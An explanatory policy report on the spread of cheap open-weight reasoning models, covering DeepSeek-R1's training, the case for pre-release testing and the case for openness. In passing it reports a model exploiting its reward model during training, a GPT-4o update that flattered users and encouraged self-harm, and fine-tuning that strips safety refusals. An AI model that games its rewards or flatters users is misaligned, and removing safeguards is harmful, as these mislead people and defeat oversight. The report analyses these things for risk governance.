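# Cheap, widely available reasoning models: misuse risks and the difficulty of governing their spread

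## What reasoning models and open weights are, and how they became cheap

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It chooses each token by running a long calculation on all the text so far. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that define this calculation. To set them, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights according to how far off each prediction is.

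A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and for a few months anyone who wanted that kind of performance had to buy it from a handful of companies. In December 2026, anyone can download a reasoning model, run it on rented machines and alter it at will. The best of these models score about as well as the best commercial systems did three months earlier, according to the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* People in the field call the most capable models at any given date the frontier.

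### Why more computation per question helps

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token. If it has to answer a hard maths problem straight away, it can do only as much work as fits into one pass through the calculation before it produces the first token of the answer. A reasoning model writes out its working first, sometimes using thousands of tokens. Each line becomes input for the next, so the model can split a problem up, carry a result forward, find a contradiction and go back.

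Older models also did better when users added a prompt like "Let's think step by step", but their training had done little to reward working that led to a right answer. Reasoning models are trained with that reward, and the benefit grows with the length of the working. Raising the effort setting on OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high typically increased accuracy on maths, science and coding tests by 10 to 30 percent. In a December 2024 experiment, a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama beat the 70-billion-parameter version on hard reasoning problems when it was given enough extra computation to answer them.

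Reasoning models have cost 10 to 74 times as much to run as ordinary ones on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. So it was far from obvious in 2024 that they would become cheap.

### Who holds the weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send questions to it through a service. The developer can therefore monitor what people ask, ban accounts, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is a very large file that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can't do any of these things to copies on other people's machines. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and deleting the original from its own page doesn't remove existing copies.

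Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, went from closed to open weights within a fortnight. Moonshot opened it as a service on 23 October 2026. Its announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the company did so on Hugging Face, the main public library for such files. Moonshot had every control that a closed developer has for twelve days, and since then has had those controls only over customers of its own service.

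A developer's control over an open-weight model comes mostly from decisions it makes before release. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit malicious use. By the company's own figures, the released version solves 81% of the problems on one hard security benchmark, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Its licence also requires any firm that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Such a licence can bind a cloud company, but it seems unlikely to stop an anonymous attacker.

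Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can keep logs and close accounts even though the developer can't. But a user who dislikes one host's rules can move to another or run the model on a rented server.

Open weights are also less than open source, which usually means publishing everything needed to rebuild a program. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard open-source definition requires. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open software, has no reason to exaggerate that gap. The gap matters little for misuse, since a person can run and retrain a model without knowing what data it was trained on.

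### Dual use, uplift and marginal risk

Arguments about these models lean on a few terms that are easy to blur.

A dual-use capability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A locksmithing course, for example, teaches people to open doors without a key, which is useful to both locksmiths and burglars. Finding flaws in software is also dual-use, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can fix it or exploit it.

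Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Suppose one beginner bakes a loaf from a cookbook and another bakes one with an experienced baker on the phone. The uplift from the baker is how much better the second loaf is, so you can't judge it without seeing the first. Similarly, a model's correct answers about chemistry are little evidence of uplift if the same answers are in the library.

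Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other available models already create. The first hardware shop on a street to sell crowbars might change the burglary rate, but a fourth would hardly change it. Because marginal risk depends on what is already available, it is an awkward measure for a series of releases, where each new model can add very little risk to the one before it while the series as a whole adds a lot.

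### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou, founded in 2023 and owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out the month before. Alibaba had already released smaller, experimental reasoning models in November 2024. DeepSeek made R1's weights free to download under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and published a detailed account of its method. Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and on 27 January the share price of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 18%.

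*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The base model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Its design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token through only a few of the model's many parts, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

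The team then used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. They gave the model problems whose answers a program could check. For maths questions with a definite result, the program compared the model's answer with the known one, and for coding tasks it ran the model's code against tests. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. They prompted the model to write out its working before its answer, but rewarded only the right answer and the right format and did not grade the working.

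For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives each answer a score relative to its group, the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here r is the reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training step then changes the weights to make text like the right answers more probable and text like the wrong ones less so, with limits on how far a single step can move the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so useful problems are those it sometimes but not always solves. An older standard method needs a second model, usually of similar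 size, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that second model, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

This stage produced R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the team had it answer each question several times and took the most common result, it reached 86.7%, another case of using more computation to improve accuracy. During training, it began to write longer answers without being asked to, and it checked its work and backtracked more often. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often in its reasoning.

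R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same line of working and did poorly outside problems with checkable answers. To get from there to R1, the team added four steps:

1. They trained the base model on a few thousand readable worked examples, made by cleaning up R1-Zero's own correct solutions with the help of human annotators and another DeepSeek model.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with a small extra reward for staying in one language.
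3. They had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the correct ones, and trained on about 600,000 of these plus 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by other models.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the stages come in this order because rewards from a scoring model become workable only once the earlier stages have made the reasoning solid. A scoring model can be fooled in ways that an answer key can't, and Guo and colleagues confined that kind of reward to the final 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer exposure led the model to exploit it. On the AIME, the model scored only 59.0% after the first stage, which the team attributed to the small number of worked examples. The later stages raised the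 score to 79.8% in the finished R1, barely above R1-Zero's 77.9%, so R1-Zero already had most of the finished model's mathematical ability. The two models differed more on a test of general chat quality, where R1-Zero scored 53.6 and R1 scored 92.3.

The last part of the release was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. To distill reasoning, developers have the strong model solve a large set of problems, discard the wrong solutions, and train a smaller model to reproduce the rest, including the working. This is far cheaper than reinforcement learning from scratch because the small model doesn't have to discover by trial and error what the large one discovered. DeepSeek applied it to existing small models from the Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family, and released those too. In February 2025, academic researchers distilled a 32-billion-parameter reasoning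 model, s1-32B, for a reported computing bill of under $50.

Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so a developer can distill a closed model without its owner's consent. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing this. Distillation can also happen by accident. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in their base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not deliberately add such text during the last phase of that training.

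### How cheap it was

The settings in the R1 paper allow a rough estimate, in tokens rather than dollars, of how much training the reasoning stage added. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. The length limit was 32,768 tokens per answer for most of the run and double that at the end. If every answer had hit the limit, the stage would have involved about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion used to train the base model. Most answers must have been much shorter. The comparison isn't exact, because generating a token and learning from it takes more computation than reading one, but the reasoning stage still looks like a modest addition to the base model.

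Dollar figures for training runs have the same problem. They tend to cover only the computer time for the runs that produced the final model. The $50 for s1-32B excludes the cost of the model the researchers started from and of the stronger model whose outputs they copied. For R1, counting only the reasoning stage leaves out the base model, and there were other expenses. The team compared training algorithms on a smaller model first, trained separate scoring models, and employed annotators to rewrite and check text. The paper lists well over a hundred authors. High-Flyer had reportedly acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted sales to China, and a price per chip-hour doesn't reflect what it takes to own a cluster like that.

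A rival that wants to build its own R1 has to consider all of these costs, but someone who downloads R1 pays none of them. People who download the model matter more than rivals when assessing misuse.

### From R1 to the models of December 2026

The open-weight models that followed are mostly larger.

| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion |
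| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | January 2026 | 1 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | preview 24 April 2026, full version 13 August | 1.6 trillion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | weights 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion |

Another Chinese line, the GLM series from Z.ai, had moved from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 by the end of the year.

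Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how far developers have extended the R1 recipe. Moonshot AI built it by training its earlier Kimi K3 much further, and says it used reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. In early 2025, Guo and colleagues wrote that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because checking each attempt took too long. Moonshot now advertises its model for long coding jobs, among other uses.

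On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was the top open-weight model on the index that Raschka uses, with 337 points. Ergo was the top American open-weight model, with 323, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon (2026), which sells the cloud computing that many customers will use to run Ergo, presents open weights as a way for companies to keep control of their own AI.

### Low price, free weights and small size

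"Cheap" can mean that a query costs little, that the weights are free, or that the model is small enough to run on ordinary hardware. People often confuse these meanings, but each kind of cheapness gives different people access to the capability.

A model can be cheap to query without having open weights. OpenAI did not release the weights of o3-mini, which beat o1 on the AIME at roughly a twelfth of the cost. Prices have kept falling since. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, reported that the average price of a paid token fell 83% between early January and mid-November 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. (That average mixes open and closed models, and some of the fall may come from customers switching to cheaper ones.) Low prices help most with work that takes many attempts, such as searching many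 programs for a flaw. But each attempt still goes through a provider's server, where someone could notice it.

Free weights let people run a model without going through its developer, but a large model needs expensive hardware. Ergo costs nothing to download, but its most compressed version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips and the full-precision version needs sixteen GPUs, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. K3.1 Pro is about two and a half times as large. Those who can't afford such machines can pay a host, and Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* gives Amazon's own price as $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. So free weights directly benefit organisations with some money and skill: companies, universities, governments, and criminal groups that can rent or steal server time. These organisations can also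 retrain the model, which a cheap hosted service might not allow. Guo and colleagues, writing about R1, warned that further training of a public model could undo its safety protections. They also rated R1's safety as moderate on its own and better when combined with a separate risk-control system, which anyone running the weights themselves can leave out.

Small models can also run without a host. In a benign example from Mozilla's report, farmers in East Africa point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. That isn't a reasoning model, but distilled reasoning models are also becoming small enough to run on people's own devices. At four bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card, while R1 at the same compression takes more than 300. A model run at home leaves no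 logs with anyone else, though it is usually weaker than the large models of its day.

Each of these also makes the others easier to get. Once R1's weights were public, anyone could use it to train smaller models without an account that DeepSeek might close, and any hosting company could undercut others selling the same model.

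## The case for testing capable models before their weights are released

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so any check on what the model can do has to come before release. Most people who want such checks to be routine or compulsory accept open weights in principle. They want the decision to release to depend on a test of the worst someone could do with the model, and would let weaker models through with little or no testing.

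The idea is older than reasoning models. In 2019 OpenAI held back the weights of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use it to flood the internet with spam, and released them nine months later, as RedMonk's *Open Weight Models* (2026) recounts. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended that the federal government define which dual-use models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available.

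Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is probably the best-known advocate of testing models before release today. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies had signed a letter defending open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a post for Anthropic, Amodei denied that the company had ever sought one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using the models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Besides measures on chips and distillation, he wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the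 risk that a model may pursue goals its developers didn't intend).

Amodei thinks open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because developers lose control of them, but he says testing should determine how much more, if any. He also rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to set up.

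Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. A testing rule would also burden Anthropic less than most developers, because it already evaluates its own models extensively before release. Amodei doesn't specify where the line for "sufficiently capable" would fall, and Anthropic's interests are a reason to examine that line closely, though they don't make the argument wrong.

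The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that does not sell models, proposes in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. The proposal is stricter than Amodei's, which asks for a test but leaves open what result should stop a release.

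### A decision that can't be reversed

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, which now has over 3 million downloads a month.

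A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, but if it waits too long, it can still publish them the next month. It therefore makes sense to test the model before deciding, though much of the burden of testing is the delay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that testing a model takes three months and that its open release would bring benefits of $100 million a month. The delay then costs $300 million. If releasing the model untested carries a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected loss is $1 billion. If the test catches a dangerous model half the time, and the developer then withholds the weights, testing reduces the expected loss by $500 million, which is $200 million more than the delay costs.

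If there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equivalent model anyway, holding back a dangerous model prevents the harm only 20% of the time. The gain falls to $100 million, which is now less than the unchanged cost of $300 million.

In general, a test is worth the delay when

$$p \times H \times d \times (1-r) > B \times t$$

where p is the chance of the harm, H its size, d the chance that the test detects the danger, r the chance that a rival releases an equivalent model, B the monthly benefit and t the delay in months. With the other figures as above, testing pays if r is below 40%. With no rival it pays if p is above 0.6%, and with the 80% rival p has to be above 3%. It's doubtful that anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a particular model that finely, so people who agree on every step of the sum can still disagree about the answer. The example also flatters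 testing a little, because it leaves out false alarms. A test that wrongly stopped a harmless model would cost all of that model's benefits.

Irreversibility matters here because it raises H. If the developer of a closed model could spot trouble and withdraw the model after a tenth of the damage, H would be $10 billion and the test would be worth only $50 million. By that reasoning, a shorter test would be enough for many closed models. But some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, happen too fast for withdrawal to help, which gives some support to Amodei's insistence on testing both open and closed models.

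### What a test of an open-weight model has to include

A developer can test a closed model as customers will use it, with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place. That test would be misleading for an open-weight model, because users can remove those safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a comparison by SaferAI, a nonprofit. The closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Opus's refusals give some protection as long as Anthropic keeps the weights private. If Anthropic published them, someone could train the refusals away, and the main effect of the refusals in testing would be to hide what the model could do without them.

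Testers therefore have to attack the model themselves, because people who download the weights can train them further, edit them directly, compress them or merge them with another model's. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, want worst-case tests to cover all of these changes, which requires full access to the weights and the model's internal states. Prompting the model as released gives only a lower bound on how dangerous it could become.

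OpenAI did part of this testing for gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The resulting versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

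A test should also compare the model with those people can already get, to measure the marginal risk of releasing it. OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of existing open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University (Zhang, 2026), reports that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on one test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably.

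Zhang proposes that testers write down in advance which attacker they have in mind. He describes attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testers can learn little about a funded group with a year from a result for a lone amateur with a weekend. With open weights, these attackers also help each other. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. A test that imitates only the ordinary user's skills would miss this.

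What counts as passing a pre-release test remains unsettled. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), an outside assessment of OpenAI's method, did not consider whether the company should release the weights. METR also noted that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for when a model reaches "High".

Passing a test is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Zhang cites the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. In the worked example, a pass lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 1% to about 0.5%. This is a serious problem for the Centre's version of the view, because a developer required to demonstrate safety might never manage it with a capable model. Amodei's version avoids this problem, but a duty to test without a pass mark might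 not stop many releases.

### How many developers run such tests

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND argue that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open ones. They propose a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches and systematically review how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met the first four approaches, and most met none.

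Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tampering tests before release. Casper is an author of both papers, so they aren't fully independent. A count of model families also doesn't show how many dangerous models went untested, since a family far below the frontier may need little testing. But if most families fulfilled none of the proposed approaches, voluntary practice was far from what supporters of testing want.

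### Tiered release

The result of a test doesn't have to be a plain yes or no. The framework by Tse and colleagues comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. It applies only to models near the frontier. The authors ask developers to weigh where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by fine-tuning, and how well society could absorb the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the dangers outpace society's resilience. Because an open-weight model can end up anywhere and in anyone's hands, a given capability should count as dangerous at a lower level than in a closed one. (Since a public download reaches every country, a cautious developer would presumably have to consider the least prepared.)

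The resulting zones resemble the Centre's tiers, although the Centre doesn't number its tiers or attach thresholds to them.

| Risk | Tse and colleagues | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Green zone: full release, with documentation and monitoring of feedback | Open access, for most systems |
| Tolerable with precautions | Yellow zone: staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while evaluation continues | Downloads for credentialed researchers only, or a sandbox where users never hold the weights |
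| Unacceptable | Red zone: suspend release pending re-evaluation | Possibly no release at all |

The Centre bases the middle tier on how medical data is shared. UK Biobank, for example, gives access only to researchers who meet its security standards. But one leaked copy of the weights would turn restricted access into open access.

Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as a practical example. Vetted security partners evaluated it first. Z.ai then widened access through its service, and published the full weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Z.ai has an interest in presenting its own release as good practice, and in a framework that leaves release decisions to developers. Still, a company known for open weights has publicly endorsed the principle that it should hold some models back.

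The framework calls for the most intensive testing of models that exceed the best closed ones, and much lighter testing of those well below. This looks like a weakness, because if the best closed models have become dangerous, an open model some way behind them may be dangerous too, and it lacks the controls that surround the closed ones. The framework does warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, and it asks developers to review their thresholds periodically.

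### Who tests, who pays and who is exempt

Developers know their models best but have an interest in releasing them. Özcan and colleagues propose that government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute lead on thresholds and methods, perhaps with security agencies supplying classified knowledge, though they concede that these institutes have different priorities. The US government's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an August 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press. The exclusion seems to result partly from a campaign by Nvidia, which sells the chips that run such models, and by a new association of small technology companies.

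Testing takes computing power and staff time, and can disrupt a launch. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, from the security company Irregular, summarises a proposal co-written by the company's chief executive that regulators require a test only when its burden is proportionate to the risk it assesses. RAND's *Canary* explains that the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme housed at TED, supports a joint RAND and METR effort to evaluate models before release. Philanthropy seems unlikely to fund tests of every capable model, and a developer that gives its weights away may have less revenue to pay for them.

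In the worked example, though, the only harm from testing was delay, and the benefit of a one-month test would equal that harm despite the 80% rival. NTIA found that the research done during a staged release usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. But many developers now wait for commercial reasons anyway, and a test that fits within that wait adds no delay. According to RedMonk's analysis, as described in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, the gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, and the reasons have shifted from safety review to commerce.

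Most small developers would be exempt. Amodei welcomes industry proposals that leave out less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The exemption would depend on capability, so a small firm with a frontier-level model would still have to test it. Someone would also have to establish that a model is weak before exempting it, and parameter count is only a rough guide. Small teams that modify a large open model are a harder case. If the original developer's test included hostile fine-tuning, it would already cover much of what these teams might do, which is another reason to require that kind of test.

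### Rivals who don't test

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without comparable tests. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and involve China's government to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

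The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading US companies antitrust protection for cooperating against security threats. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a schedule, once the models passed independent risk evaluations. Under this plan, testing would lead to more open releases. The plan would not stop a Chinese developer from skipping the tests, but it might win over some of that developer's users.

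A lone developer's test may also be worth more than the worked example suggests. If the rival's model comes out at the start of the three-month wait, users can get the benefits from it instead. An 80% chance of this lowers the expected cost of waiting from $300 million to $60 million, which is less than the $100 million gain. The developer that waited still loses customers, so it may refuse a test that would be worthwhile for everyone else. If the rival's model arrives only after the three months, the cost stays at $300 million.

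A test can also give defenders a warning. With the 80% rival, the test detects $400 million of expected harm that the developer can't prevent by holding back its own model. If the warning let defenders halve that harm, the total gain would be $300 million, enough to cover the cost of the original delay. This only works if defenders hear about the result, and in 2024 NTIA recommended making test results as public as possible.

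## The case for keeping capable models open

Many technology companies think the greater danger is that governments will restrict open weights too soon. They made this argument in a public letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, to which Amodei replied. Microsoft organised the letter, according to the software developer Willison in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories in the launch copy of 24 July (NVIDIA, 2026), 235 by Willison's count on 2 August, and about 270 in a later copy (Microsoft, 2026).

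The signatories argue that open models let a start-up or a university build on a model that someone else paid to train, and use a small, cheap model for routine jobs instead of paying frontier prices for everything. They expect this to increase competition in chips and cloud services as well as in models. Customers can also keep their data on their own machines and avoid being locked in to one supplier. They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models about as good as the attackers', and that if advanced AI is available only through a few closed models, one breach or failure could affect everyone who relies on them.

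The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", though they don't reject testing. Amodei wants evidence about a model before its release. The signatories don't specify whether a laboratory result would be enough to demonstrate harm. If the harm has to happen in the world first, the evidence will arrive when nobody can withdraw the weights.

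### What the signatories gain

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. Microsoft rents out computers that customers can use to run open models. Meta has published the weights of models such as Llama 2 but makes most of its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away. It presumably gains if outsiders improve the model, or if free models limit what its rivals can charge.

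Google and OpenAI signed during the weekend after the launch, which is harder to explain this way because they sell mostly closed models. But signing didn't commit either company to releasing anything. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

### When a closed model was switched off

The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* recounts a recent example of the worry about single points of failure. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from that model and from Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to enforce a nationality rule across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide for nearly three weeks. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter complaining that the order had taken the best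 models away from defenders.

A company running an open-weight model on its own machines would have been unaffected by the shutdown. However, Anthropic protested that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the capability that worried the government. If so, many customers could have switched to another closed model. The shutdown therefore gives customers a good reason to have several suppliers. It gives a reason to prefer open weights mainly to customers outside the United States, who may fear that the US government could cut off all the American suppliers at once.

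The Next Web accuses Anthropic of making the letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when it objected that a restriction doesn't remove a capability that is available elsewhere. But The Next Web also notes that Anthropic was asking to keep selling a model it controlled, which is different from publishing the weights.

### Marginal risk, step by step

The main analytical tool on this side comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The two lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford, and some of their co-authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which all have a stake in openness. Their method for estimating marginal risk has six steps, which they apply to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software:

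1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who might carry it out and their resources. In this case, they are individual hackers, small groups and states.
2. **Establish the existing risk without open models.** Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
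3. **List the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first and fix what they find. They also layer their protections, so that one flaw isn't enough to get in, and pay outsiders to report bugs.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had managed to automate this work with open models. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, since a developer can't easily tell whether a person looking for a flaw wants to fix it or exploit it.
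5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk.** Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access than attackers to their own systems.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

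They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when they applied the same method to sexual images of real people made without consent, they found considerable marginal risk, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the method's six steps and found six incomplete. The risks in those six studies were therefore unproven, but not shown to be small.

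Kapoor and colleagues wrote this in February 2024, before reasoning models appeared and when open models were much weaker. Steps 4 and 6 are now the most outdated. A lack of successful attacks meant little if open models were too weak to help, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hard security benchmark suggests that they no longer are. If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, attackers who rely on them are only a few months behind too, and the better access assumed in step 6 may not last long enough for defenders to use it. Zhang reports that by August 2025 the best models, including open ones, were within five percentage points of estimated human expert performance on a biology troubleshooting test.

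In 2024, a capable attacker would often have got more from a closed model than from an open one because the closed model was better. Now that open models are nearly as good, their marginal risk over closed ones comes mostly from the loss of monitoring, bans and refusals. Losing those controls adds a lot of risk if they stop most misuse of closed models, but little if attackers easily get around them. Estimating the marginal risk of open models therefore also requires estimating how well closed developers' safeguards work.

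Small additions to risk can also build up unnoticed if analysts compare each model only with the one before it. Ten increases of 10%, for example, multiply the expected harm by about 2.6. One remedy is to also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in early 2024. According to Tse and colleagues, most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools and other models.

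Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the method as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. It can't be used to weigh risks against benefits or to assess risks that nobody has thought of.

### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

The letter begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories expect AI to become safer in the same way, by letting many people inspect it. The Linux Foundation, which signed the letter and supports shared software projects, draws on the same history in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

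The comparison between open models and open-source software holds fairly well for finding faults. A programmer who finds a bug in shared code can point to the faulty lines and propose a correction, which the maintainers can send out as an update. Nobody can read a model's weights in this way, because they are billions of numbers, but outsiders can still find faults by experiment, and having the weights helps. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 enabled independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Some research on how models work internally can't be done through a hosted service.

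The comparison with open-source software holds less well for repairing faults. Nobody has to install a corrected version of either a model or a program, and plenty of computers run old software. But someone who runs software with a security hole is usually among the people it endangers, so they have a reason to update. If a model's fault is that it will help write malware, people who want malware have a reason to keep the old version.

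Open review seems useful for faults that hurt a model's own users, such as bias or a hidden backdoor, but it does much less about faults that let users misuse the model to hurt other people.

### Displacement and dependence

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the case from the position of countries that can't build frontier models. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Auditors would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might not fall.

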